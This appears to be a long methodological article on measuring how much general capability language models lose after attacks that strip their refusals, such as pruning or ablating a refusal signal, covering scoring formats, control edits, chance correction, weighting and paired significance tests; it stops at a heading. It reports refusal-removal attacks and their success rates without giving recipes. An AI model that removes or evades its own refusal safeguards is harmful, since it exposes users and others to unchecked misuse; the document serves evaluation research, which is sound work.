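In generative scoring, the model writes an answer and a program extracts the choice from the text. For the question about the cold glass, the prompt contains the four options and an instruction to answer with a letter. The model might write, "The water comes from the surrounding air, so the answer is (B)." The program searches for a letter after the words "answer is", finds B and marks the answer as correct. If the model writes "Condensation from the air", the program finds no letter and normally marks the answer as wrong, even though it is correct.

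The extraction rule can miss correct answers or give credit for wrong ones. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) warns that a rigid rule may miss a correct choice embedded in a conversational sentence. *Refiner* (2024) gives an example of a rule that was too loose. An ARC-Challenge question asked for the most likely afternoon temperature, and the model chose option B, 41°F, adding that option C, 78°F, was unlikely. Option C was correct, and the program gave the model credit because it found that option in the text.

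A trivial formatting quirk can affect a noticeable share of answers. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) reports that 7.4% of the outputs in a set of retrieval tests began with a colon and a line break. All of these would have scored zero if the scoring program had not skipped those characters.

Despite these problems, generative scoring is the natural choice for models that reason before they answer, because log-likelihood scoring in its usual form doesn't let them write out their reasoning. Generative scoring is also closer to how people use a model.

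### How each format can mislead after an attack

Generative scoring counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so it mixes lost knowledge with lost formatting. Suppose the original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives 10 unreadable answers, while the modified model answers 710 correctly and gives 120 unreadable answers. The drop is 9 points, but both models are right on about 81% of their readable answers. Most of the drop may therefore come from formatting, although the modified model may also write unreadable answers mainly to questions it can't solve. Reading a sample of the unreadable answers, or scoring the same questions by log-likelihood, helps distinguish these explanations.

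Log-likelihood scoring has the opposite weakness. One of the four options always ranks highest, so the score can stay high even when the model no longer writes coherent text. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) measured a related gap in models that had been pruned to make them smaller. Of the questions the original model could answer both by writing and by choosing among options, the pruned model could still choose the right option but no longer write the answer for 12% in English, 34% in Russian and 39% in Swahili. Log-likelihood scoring would have shown no loss on these questions.

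Asking the same questions in both formats makes these errors visible. A fall in the generative score alone suggests damage to writing or formatting, while a fall in both scores is better evidence that the model has lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

It also helps to check whether the model's text is usable. *Mask2Shield* (2026), a paper on a defence against pruning attacks, used a judge model to count valid responses after parts of a defended model were deleted. All 313 responses were valid with up to 2% of the model deleted, 213 with 5% deleted, and none with 10% deleted.

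A simple count of repeated phrases is less reliable. *ShortOPD* (2026) found that repetition rose as a model lost its first dozen or so layers, then fell sharply once the text became incoherent, even though the damage was much worse by then. Fluent text doesn't prove that a model is intact either. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes sharp losses in mathematics and coding while writing quality was still largely normal.

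### Checking the setup

The original model's scores should be close to published ones for the same format. Wu and colleagues, for example, report that Mixtral-8x7B scored 79.3% on ARC-Challenge before their attack. Borchmann had measured 59.9% for the base version of that model when each option was scored separately and 83.3% when the model saw all the options, so 79.3% looks plausible if the model saw them all. But in the same table, the much newer GPT-OSS-20B scores only 39.1% before the attack. The 40-point gap more likely reflects a fault in the prompt or the answer reading than ignorance of school science, so a small drop from that score is weak evidence of what the attack did.

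No score should be far below chance, either. Guessing would score between about 47% and 53% on WinoGrande's 1,267 questions in 19 runs out of 20, and between about 21% and 29% on OpenBookQA's 500 questions. A score well below these ranges, such as the 13% on WinoGrande mentioned earlier, usually means the program is misreading answers. A strong preference for one answer position can also cause such a score, but only if the correct answers are unevenly spread over the positions.

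For generative scoring, the evaluator should report separately, for each model, the share of answers that are unreadable and the share that reached the length limit before finishing. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports the second figure as "truncation". Truncation matters most for reasoning models, because an edit that makes a model more verbose can push its answer past the limit.

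The evaluator should run the unmodified model twice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that a model's answers can vary with the hardware, the software and the other questions in the batch, even without random sampling, because computers round each intermediate result. The differences between the two runs show how much of this variation comes from the setup itself.

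The second run should shuffle the questions, because an exact repeat may be uninformative. When Abbas and colleagues repeated a run with the same batches, no answers changed, but rearranging the batches changed up to 0.6% of answers at ordinary 16-bit precision and between 0.8% and 6.4% with one 8-bit compression method. In two of the six models tested, rearranging the batches changed more answers than the compression did.

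### Adding a control edit

Even a clean comparison of two models can't show why the modified one got worse. Almost any change to a trained network may do some damage, whatever its purpose. A control edit of the same size that doesn't target refusals helps separate damage specific to removing refusals from damage that any such edit would cause.

The control should resemble the attack in everything except its target. If the attack disables 500 units of the network, the control disables 500 randomly chosen units in the same layers. If the attack trains the model further, a suitable control is the same amount of training on harmless material. The evaluator then scores the original, the attacked model and the control on the same questions.

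Suppose the attacked model loses 4 points. If the control also loses 4, the damage probably has little to do with refusals. If the control loses nothing, the attack has probably damaged something the model uses for both refusals and ordinary tasks. The full 4-point drop still matters for judging how dangerous the attacked model is, since that is the model people would use. The difference between the two models' losses matters for the claim that safety and capability are separable.

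In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) edited six models to remove an internal signal linked to refusal, and made a matching edit that removed a randomly chosen signal instead. They tested all the versions on the same sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, using generative scoring with no worked examples. The table gives each model's original accuracy in per cent, and the change after each edit in percentage points.

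| Model | Original accuracy | Change with refusal signal removed | Change with random signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

In five of the models, neither edit moved the score by more than 0.7 points. Removing the refusal signal lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 2.1 points, while the random edit raised it by 0.1. We would expect this difference if removing refusals does damage of its own, but the drop is a net loss of 21 answers in a single model and could be noise.

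The original scores are also odd in that Qwen3-14B does worse than the smaller Qwen3-8B. The models could write only four tokens, and the program took the first A, B, C or D it found, so it may have misread some answers. A control edit can't correct misread answers.

One random edit is not enough, because different random edits can have different effects. In another part of the same study, the researchers measured how well a model could tell its own replies from ones that an attacker had steered. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 27.6 points on this measure, but it scored between 6.0 and 15.8 after each of ten random edits. So random edits that barely changed MMLU accuracy could have large effects elsewhere.

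A random edit can also do more harm than a targeted one. Wei and colleagues found that a model's average accuracy fell below 50% when they deleted a random 10% of its weights, but stayed above 50% when they deleted the weights that mattered least for safety. If a control does worse than the attack, the attack wasn't necessarily harmless, because the random choice may have included more of the weights that the model needs for every task.

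The evaluator should test the control's refusals as well as its accuracy. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that random edits left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged but raised the attack success rate of the 1.7B version from 0.22 to 0.45. General damage may therefore be enough to weaken refusals in a small model.

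## Computing the drops and the average: a published table worked through

The arithmetic is simple once both models have answered the same questions, but the same scores can make the damage look slight or serious depending on how an author presents them. The table of benchmark results that Wu and colleagues published with their attack is a good example. It contains 40 pairs of scores, covering eight models from seven developers on the five benchmarks described earlier, before and after an attack that disables a small part of each network.

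### Three measures of the same loss

Besides the absolute drop in percentage points and the relative drop, an author can report chance-corrected retention, which first subtracts what guessing would earn:

retention = (modified score − chance level) / (original score − chance level)

On ARC-Challenge, the eight models averaged 59.4% before the attack and 52.8% after it. The absolute drop is 6.6 points, or about 77 of the benchmark's 1,172 questions. The relative drop is 6.6/59.4, or 11%. Guessing scores 25%, so the models started 34.4 points above chance and ended 27.8 points above it. They lost 6.6/34.4, or 19%, of their above-chance performance.

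The relative drop makes damage on multiple-choice tests look smaller than it is, because its denominator includes points that a model could earn by guessing. If the average had fallen from 59.4% to 25%, the models would have shown no knowledge of school science and retention would have been zero, but the relative drop would have been only 58%.

The table applies the three measures to each benchmark's average over the eight models.

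| Benchmark | Before | After | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 74.9% | 70.2% | 4.7 | 6% | 81% |
| RTE | 80.8% | 77.9% | 2.9 | 4% | 91% |
| WinoGrande | 50.3% | 47.9% | 2.4 | 5% | Meaningless |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0% | 51.4% | 4.6 | 8% | 85% |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.4% | 52.8% | 6.6 | 11% | 81% |

Retention is not a useful measure for WinoGrande. The average was 0.3 points above chance before the attack and 2.1 points below it afterwards, so the formula gives −2.1/0.3, or −700%. When the original score is this close to chance, even a tiny change in it changes the ratio greatly.

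Retention also depends on which score is treated as no skill. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 79.9% to 73.3% on CoLA. It kept 78% of its score above the 50% chance level, but only 39% of its score above the majority baseline of 69.1%. Retention figures should therefore be reported with their baseline.

When scores are near the top of the scale, it helps to look at error rates too. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 88.6% to 74.2%, a relative drop of 16%, but its error rate more than doubled, from 11.4% to 25.8%.

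Correcting for chance is already common when researchers compare unrelated models. In Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the company explains that its public ranking of open models stopped using raw scores and put each benchmark on a scale from the random baseline to the highest possible score. A collection of tasks called CORE works in the same way. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) describes its score as the mean of "centered" accuracies, which are 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect score and negative below chance:

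centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The list of 22 CORE tasks in *MoME* (2026) includes ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande.

Averaging the five retention figures would let WinoGrande's −700% dominate the result. It is safer to average the centred accuracies first, then divide the average after the attack by the average before it, so that no single benchmark dominates. For the eight models, average centred accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.33, so they kept 82% of their above-chance performance. The plain average over the five benchmarks fell from 64.3% to 60.0%, a drop of 4.3 points, or 7% in relative terms. The same results could therefore be reported accurately as a 4-point drop or as a loss of nearly a fifth of above-chance performance.

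### What the average hides

The next table gives every drop in points. A negative number means that the score rose.

| Model | CoLA | RTE | WinoGrande | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | −1.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | **14.4** | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | **20.8** | 4.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −0.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | −5.2 | **11.9** | 2.1 |
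| Qwen1.5-MoE | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | **13.8** | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | **23.8** | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.6 | −2.2 | 6.2 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| OpenPangu-Pro-MoE | 8.2 | **16.3** | 8.1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack left general language and reasoning ability largely intact, and much of the table supports this. Of the 40 scores, 22 moved by 3 points or less. No model's average fell by as much as 9 points, whereas the crude edit by Wei and colleagues described earlier lowered a model's score by 23 points and left it no better than guessing. The attack affected refusals far more than these benchmark scores, raising the average attack success rate from 7.4% to 64.9%. The models whose refusals weakened most were not generally the ones that lost the most accuracy. GPT-OSS had the largest rise in attack success and one of the smallest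 drops in accuracy, while DeepSeek-MoE had the smallest rise in attack success and one of the larger drops in accuracy.

The bold figures are harder to square with the claim that performance was preserved. Six of the eight models lost more than 10 points on one benchmark:

- DeepSeek-MoE fell from 75.1% to 51.3% on CoLA, which is close to a coin toss and far below the majority baseline.
- Phi-3.5-MoE fell from 63.9% to 43.1% on ARC-Challenge and lost more than half of its above-chance performance.
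- OpenPangu fell from 89.9% to 73.6% on RTE.
- Mixtral fell from 79.3% to 67.4% on ARC-Challenge.
- Qwen3-30B and Qwen1.5-MoE each lost about 14 points on OpenBookQA.

The large losses fell on four different benchmarks, so averaging over benchmarks and over models diluted them. DeepSeek-MoE's 23.8-point loss on CoLA adds 4.8 points to the model's average loss over five benchmarks, 3.0 points to the average CoLA loss over eight models, and 0.6 points to the overall average loss.

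An average can also be far from every individual result. The mean drop on CoLA is 4.8 points before rounding, but five of the eight models changed by 0.2 points or less, and the other three lost 6.6, 8.2 and 23.8. On RTE, OpenPangu accounts for most of the total loss, and without it the mean drop would be 1.0 point instead of 2.9. The mean of eight models is of little use to someone who downloads one of them and needs to know whether that one is damaged.

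Breaking the average down by model can also test an author's explanation. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall on ARC-Challenge mainly to "smaller or more sensitive models". Size does not fit the results, since the four smallest models, with 14 to 31 billion weights, lost 1.7 points on average, while the four largest lost 11.6. Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral may be more sensitive, but so far calling them that only restates that their scores fell.

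### Scores with no room to fall

Some of the small drops in the table are almost no evidence of whether the attack did damage, because the original score was already near or below chance. Phi-3.5-MoE scored 13.0% on WinoGrande before and after the attack, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B scored 36.2% on CoLA both times. Each of these pairs enters the average as a drop of zero, the same as if the attack had left a working ability intact.

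The average over all the models can hide this problem. Before the attack, some WinoGrande scores were well above the level expected from guessing, such as 75.0% for Qwen3-30B and 69.4% for GPT-OSS, while others were far below it, such as 13.0% and 31.3%. The mean was 50.3%, about what eight models would score if they were all guessing.

The models' developers report far better results:

- **Phi-3.5-MoE.** Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 81.3% on WinoGrande, 89.6% on OpenBookQA and 91.0% on ARC-Challenge. The attack paper has 13.0%, 35.2% and 63.9% for the unmodified model. Microsoft put five or ten worked examples in its prompts, which can help, but examples alone are unlikely to account for a difference of 68 points.
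- **Hunyuan-A13B.** The attack paper has it at 33.1% on ARC-Challenge. According to Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), it scores 71.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when it reasons before answering. It is hard to see how such a model could be nearly ignorant of school science.
- **OpenPangu.** Huawei's model scored 49.6% on WinoGrande and 27.1% on ARC-Challenge before the attack. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) lists 75.6% on WinoGrande for the base version and 73.7% on GPQA-Diamond for the finished model.

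Wu and colleagues don't give the scoring format, so the cause of the low OpenBookQA scores is unknown. The scoring program may have looked for an answer too early. Hunyuan-A13B writes out its reasoning unless the user turns this off, and GPT-OSS and OpenPangu are also reasoning models. All three scored below 36% on OpenBookQA. But two of them did well on RTE, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which also scored low on OpenBookQA, is not a reasoning model.

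Another possibility is that the program scored each answer option separately, which can greatly lower a strong model's score. Borchmann noticed that most researchers who began showing all the options for ARC-Challenge did not do so for other tests. That could explain why Phi-3.5-MoE did so much better on ARC-Challenge than on OpenBookQA, but not how Qwen3-30B reached 88.6% on OpenBookQA in the same table, unless the format differed between models.

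Running the original model in a second format usually shows whether a low score reflects the model or the setup. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* has an example of each on ARC-Challenge. LLaMAntino-3-ANITA-8B scored 45.7% when it had to answer at once in an exact form, and 75.4% when it could reason first and the program read its answers more flexibly, so its low score came from the setup. Minerva-7B scored 26.2% and 25.4% in the same two settings, so it seems unable to do the task.

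Even without rerunning the tests, a reader can exclude the scores that were too low to begin with. Four models scored under 36% on OpenBookQA before the attack, and their mean drop was 2.1 points. The other four lost 7.2 points on average. The published mean of 4.6 points covers both groups, but only the 7.2-point drop comes from models that were clearly doing the task.

Which scores to leave out should depend only on the original model's results. Dropping scores because they show no damage would inflate the average loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) follows a fixed rule of this kind. Besides the full CORE average, it reports an average over 17 of the 22 tasks, excluding those on which its reference models stayed too close to chance or did not improve consistently during training.

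A simple rule for the attack table is to keep a score only if the original model scored at least a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. The cutoff is then 62.5% for two-option questions and 43.75% for four-option questions. This rule keeps 26 of the 40 pairs.

| Average over the five benchmarks | All 40 pairs | The 26 usable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| After the attack | 60.0% | 72.5% |
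| Absolute drop | 4.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Relative drop | 7% | 7% |
| Retention | 82% | 86% |

The absolute drop grows, as expected, but retention improves because some of the excluded scores fell too. For example, OpenPangu went from 49.6% to 41.5% on WinoGrande. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had shown no common sense on this test that it could lose. It is more likely that more of its answers became unreadable or that it began to favour one option. Scores near the floor can therefore make the average damage look larger than it is, as well as hide real damage.

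The rule also shows that the evidence is uneven. All six losses above 10 points pass the rule, but none of Hunyuan-A13B's five scores do. Hunyuan-A13B has the smallest mean drop of the eight models, at 1.6 points, so the table provides the weakest evidence for the model that looks least harmed.

### Damage as a curve

Most attacks can be made stronger or weaker, and a stronger setting usually weakens refusals further but causes more side effects. A table with one "before" and one "after" describes only the setting the author chose to report.

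*NeuroStrike* gives scores on six benchmarks, averaged over all the models tested, at three settings that remove progressively more of the network.

| Benchmark | Original | Mildest | Default | Harshest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 29.9% |
| HellaSwag | 53.4% | 49.7% | 47.0% | 38.5% |
| WinoGrande | 62.9% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 52.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 40.9% | 43.9% | 41.2% | 34.5% |
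| RTE | 69.1% | 72.8% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| CoLA | 65.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| Mean | 56.2% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 47.5% |

The paper describes the damage at the default setting as moderate on some reasoning tasks, and says that most models largely maintain their performance. That is fair if the damage is measured in points, since the mean drop is 3.8 and the largest is 6.4, on HellaSwag. The damage looks worse after correcting for chance, because these models started much closer to chance than most of those discussed above. ARC-Challenge fell by 5.3 points, which is 12% of the original score but 26% of the above-chance performance. At the harshest setting, the models kept only 24% of their above-chance performance on ARC-Challenge and 19% on WinoGrande. That setting also broke the model mentioned earlier, so its collapse may account for part of the fall.

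Across the three settings, the scores on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande fall at every step, as expected if removing more of the network does more harm. This pattern makes it much more believable that the 3-point drop on ARC-Challenge at the mildest setting is real than that setting alone would. RTE rises by 3.7 points, falls to 4.6 below the original, then stays there although the attack has become much stronger. CoLA goes up, down and up again. Damage that grew steadily with the attack would not produce these patterns, so a change of 3 or 4 points on either RTE or CoLA is weak evidence of a change in capability.

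A curve also shows how close a model is to breaking down. Wu and colleagues ran the benchmarks at their default setting but also measured attack success at a stronger one, where some responses from Qwen1.5-MoE and OpenPangu collapsed into repeated words or sentences. These two models also had the largest mean drops at the default setting, 6.7 and 8.7 points. Those drops were probably early signs of the breakdown, which were not visible in the average for all eight models.

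The simplest way to show all this is a graph with attack strength along the bottom and one line per benchmark, starting from the unmodified model. Strength could be the share of the network that the attack disables or, for attacks that retrain the model, the number of training steps. A control edit belongs on the same graph, at the same strengths.

To compare two attacks, it is better to put the attack success rate on the horizontal axis. Suppose one attack reaches 60% success and lowers accuracy by 2 points, while another reaches 90% and lowers it by 5. These figures don't show which attack does less harm at the same success rate, because the first might lower accuracy by 8 points if it were strengthened to reach 90%. A curve for each attack would show which does less harm wherever the two cover the same range of success rates. The same graph would prevent an author from taking the attack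 success rate from a strong setting and the accuracy from a mild one.

### When a score rises

Eight of the 40 scores in the attack table went up. Mixtral gained 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, DeepSeek-MoE gained 2.2 on ARC-Challenge, and the other six scores rose by 2 points or less. Wu and colleagues suggest that some models benefit slightly from losing their safety constraints, and that the attack may reveal abilities the constraints had suppressed.

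That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. Many of the gains come from only a few questions. GPT-OSS's 1.2-point improvement on RTE is three more correct answers out of 277, which could easily be luck.

A change in style can also raise a score. If the original model adds caveats to its answers, the scoring program may fail to find the answer letter, and an edited model that answers bluntly will score higher without being more capable. Removing refusals would also raise the score of a model that refuses harmless questions, although the questions in this suite are unlikely to prompt refusals.

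A third possibility is that the models shifted towards the more common answer. In *NeuroStrike*, the average CoLA score rose from 65.6% to 68.0% at the mildest setting. Both figures are below the majority baseline, so the models could have produced the whole gain by answering "acceptable" more often, even while getting worse at spotting unacceptable sentences.

A real improvement should also show up on similar tests, but Mixtral's does not. It gained 5.2 points on OpenBookQA but lost 11.9 on ARC-Challenge, the other science test. DeepSeek-MoE gained 2.2 on ARC-Challenge and lost 5.6 on OpenBookQA. If the attack had released an ability, the model would be unlikely to improve on one set of science questions and get worse on the other.

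Some of the losses are doubtful for the same reason. If the attack had damaged knowledge of science, models that lost a lot on OpenBookQA should generally have lost a lot on ARC-Challenge too. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two drops is −0.44. With so few models, that is compatible with no relationship, but it shows no sign of the positive correlation that shared damage would produce. Qwen3-30B lost 14.4 points on OpenBookQA and nothing on ARC-Challenge. It may have lost an ability that only OpenBookQA tests, such as combining a fact with everyday knowledge, or the attack may have changed how it responds to a particular prompt. Scoring both benchmarks in a second format would help distinguish these explanations.

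Rises, whatever their cause, are a problem for averages because they cancel losses. At the mildest setting in *NeuroStrike*, the mean over six benchmarks fell by only 0.2 points, although three benchmarks lost between 3.0 and 3.7 points and the other three gained between 2.4 and 3.7. The average size of a change, ignoring direction, was 3.2 points. A reader who saw only the mean would think the model had barely changed. Cancellation matters little in the eight-model table, where the rises add up to 12.5 points and the falls to 183.2.

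### Weighting the tasks

Nearly every attack paper gives each benchmark the same weight. This looks neutral, but it builds in several choices.

A one-point drop does not mean the same thing on every benchmark. A perfect score is 50 points above guessing on a two-option task and 75 points above it on a four-option task. Three of the five tasks have two options, so a model with perfect scores that lost every relevant ability would drop by only 60 points on average. Centred accuracy removes this inconsistency.

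Nor do individual questions count equally. Because RTE is so short, one of its questions moves the average 4.6 times as much as one WinoGrande question. Small benchmarks also give noisier scores. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out how this noise passes into a weighted average. If the errors on different tasks are independent, then

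variance of the average = *w*₁² × variance of task 1 + *w*₂² × variance of task 2 + …

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights, here all 1/5. For a model with the average scores in the attack table, RTE supplies under 7% of the questions but about 35% of the variance. The paper also warns that one average being higher than another does not establish that the first model is better, because the comparison ignores this variance.

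One option is to weight each benchmark by its number of questions. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that stand in for people in psychology experiments, argues against weighting by statistical precision. That method suits combining several measurements of one quantity, but a benchmark suite covers different abilities. Under precision weighting, one large test could dominate the total and hide a failure on a smaller test that matters just as much. The argument applies here too, since RTE's small size doesn't make it less important that a model can judge whether one sentence follows from another.

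Five equal weights are not quite right either if the aim is to treat abilities equally, because two of the five benchmarks test school science. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on commercial work, deals with a similar imbalance by averaging within each field first and then across fields, so its 11 tasks in human resources count for as much as its 23 in procurement and operations. The same method would average the attack papers' OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge results into one science score and give it the same weight as each of the scores for grammar, inference and common sense.

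The choice of weights makes little difference to the average across all eight models. The mean drop is 4.3 points with five equal weights, 4.5 when every question counts equally, and 3.9 when science counts once. The choice can matter more for a single model. Phi-3.5-MoE's mean drop is 4.0 points with equal weights and 5.7 when every question counts equally, because nearly all of its loss was on a large benchmark. An author who picks the weights after seeing the results could make a drop look smaller, which is a reason to fix them beforehand.

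However, no reasonable set of weights would have revealed the six large losses, because any average spreads a loss on one test over all the others. The full table shows these losses better, with the drop for every model on every benchmark and a mark against each original score that was too low to fall. If there is room for only two numbers per model, the mean drop and the largest drop are a good choice. For Qwen3-30B, they are 2.9 and 14.4.

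## Testing whether a drop is more than noise

A model's scores before and after the edit will nearly always differ a little, even if the edit did no harm. A significance test estimates how often a drop at least as large as the observed one would appear if the edit had not changed the model's ability.

If the modified model gets eight fewer RTE questions right, it is eight questions worse on RTE, and no test is needed to show that. Using RTE's 277 questions to judge a skill is less certain, because another 277 questions would have given a somewhat different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set of questions. This is a simplification, since nobody drew ARC-Challenge at random from all possible science questions, but it lets us calculate the size of the uncertainty.

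### The uncertainty in one score

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that the model would get on the whole imaginary collection. For a score *p* on *n* right-or-wrong questions,

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

For a model that scores 80% on RTE, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 277) = 0.024, or 2.4 points. About 95% of the time, the measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, or 4.7 points either way. The next table repeats this calculation for all five benchmarks, using scores close to the eight-model averages in the attack table.

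| Benchmark | Questions | Example score | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | 75% | 1.3 points | ± 2.6 |
| RTE | 277 | 80% | 2.4 points | ± 4.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 50% | 1.4 points | ± 2.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 56% | 2.2 points | ± 4.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 59% | 1.4 points | ± 2.8 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Larger modern suites also give noisy scores when some of their tests are short. Young gives standard errors of 0.7 to 3.9 points for single scores on his five capability tests, and treats changes of 1 or 2 points as noise.

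The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't true when they come in groups. On a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. The twin sentences that remain in WinoGrande are a milder case, and CoLA's sentences may be too, since linguists often write examples in contrasting sets. The usual remedy is to treat each group, rather than each question, as the unit of analysis.

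### Why two scores on the same questions are not independent

If the two models had answered different questions, the standard error of the drop would combine both models' errors:

standard error of the drop = √(SE² of the original + SE² of the modified model)

For two models scoring around 80% on RTE, this formula gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a drop of 2.9 points would be less than one standard error. But the formula is wrong for a before-and-after comparison, because both models answer the same questions. If RTE happens to contain unusually easy questions, both scores rise, and most of that increase cancels when we subtract one from the other. The more often the two models get the same questions right, the more of it cancels.

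*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 8 billion weights with each other on ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and two other tests, which gave 40 comparisons. To detect the same gap, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a calculation that used the pairing. In half of the comparisons, this ratio was between 1.60 and 2.75.

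Those were different models, some from different companies. An original and its edited copy usually agree more, so pairing should help more. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, where the typical saving was a factor of 4.2.

Kotawala also warns against planning a paired comparison by taking the sample size from an ordinary calculator and reducing it according to the correlation between the models. Three of the five tools and formulas he checked give the size for one of two separate groups, so this method leaves out half of the variance. In his example, those three led to a sample of 515 questions, when the correct number was 1,028.

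### The McNemar test

The paired test starts by sorting the questions into four groups. Here is an invented RTE result:

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 204 | 18 | 222 |
| Original model wrong | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 214 | 63 | 277 |

The original model scores 80.1% and the modified model 77.3%. On 249 of the 277 questions, both models are right or both are wrong, so these questions don't affect the drop. The other 28 are flips, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Only the original model is right on 18 of them, and only the modified model on 10, so the drop is (18 − 10)/277, or 2.9 points.

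The test follows from writing each model's true accuracy as a sum of two probabilities:

original accuracy = P(both right) + P(lost)

modified accuracy = P(both right) + P(gained)

These are equal only if a loss is exactly as likely as a gain. So if the edit had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be like the toss of a fair coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues adapted it to detect damage to language models. With *b* losses and *c* gains, their version calculates the chance of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses:

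*p* = [C(*b*+*c*, *b*) + C(*b*+*c*, *b*+1) + … + C(*b*+*c*, *b*+*c*)] / 2^(*b*+*c*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The test is called exact because it counts the possibilities instead of approximating them with a bell curve. Of the 268,435,456 possible sequences of 28 tosses, 24,821,333 contain 18 or more heads, so *p* is 0.09, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. An edit that had no effect on accuracy would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in eleven.

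With 19 losses and 9 gains, *p* would be 0.044 and the result would count as significant, although only one loss and one gain have changed. On a benchmark this small, reporting the *p*-value itself makes more sense than sorting results into significant and not significant.

ARC-Challenge gives much stronger evidence. A drop of 6.6 points, the average in the attack table, could come from 127 losses and 50 gains, which would give a *p* of about 3 in a billion. Much of the difference from RTE is due to the larger number of flips. If the same 177 flips had the RTE example's ratio of losses to gains, there would be 114 losses and 63 gains, and *p* would still be about 0.0001.

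This test is one-sided, meaning it can detect only drops. That suits a check for damage, but the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the results. An evaluator equally interested in gains needs the two-sided test, which doubles the *p*-value in the RTE example to 0.18.

Researchers often sample several answers to each question from models that reason before answering. RTE has 277 questions, so treating ten answers to each as 2,770 independent results would make the *p*-value far too small. Kübler and colleagues first average each model's scores on each question. They then randomly choose, for each question, whether to swap the two models' averages. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled data give a drop at least as large as the real one.

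### How small a drop each benchmark can detect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real drop of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For the one-sided test with a threshold of 0.05, the smallest drop that meets this standard is approximately

smallest detectable drop = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(flip rate / *n*)

The 1.645 comes from the threshold and the 0.842 from the 80%. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip in either direction. More flips make a drop of a given size harder to detect, because losses and gains add noise even when they nearly cancel.

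| Benchmark | 5% flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1.7 points | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| RTE | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| All 4,259 questions together | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

These figures are slightly optimistic. In Kotawala's simulations of 500-question benchmarks, the exact test typically had 76% power when the approximation predicted 80%.

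At a 10% flip rate, RTE will usually miss a true drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model. Attack papers often report drops of that size on RTE, which has too few examples to show whether they are real. Pooling the five benchmarks would detect a loss of just over one point, but only if the damage is spread across all of them.

### What happened when Kübler and colleagues tried it

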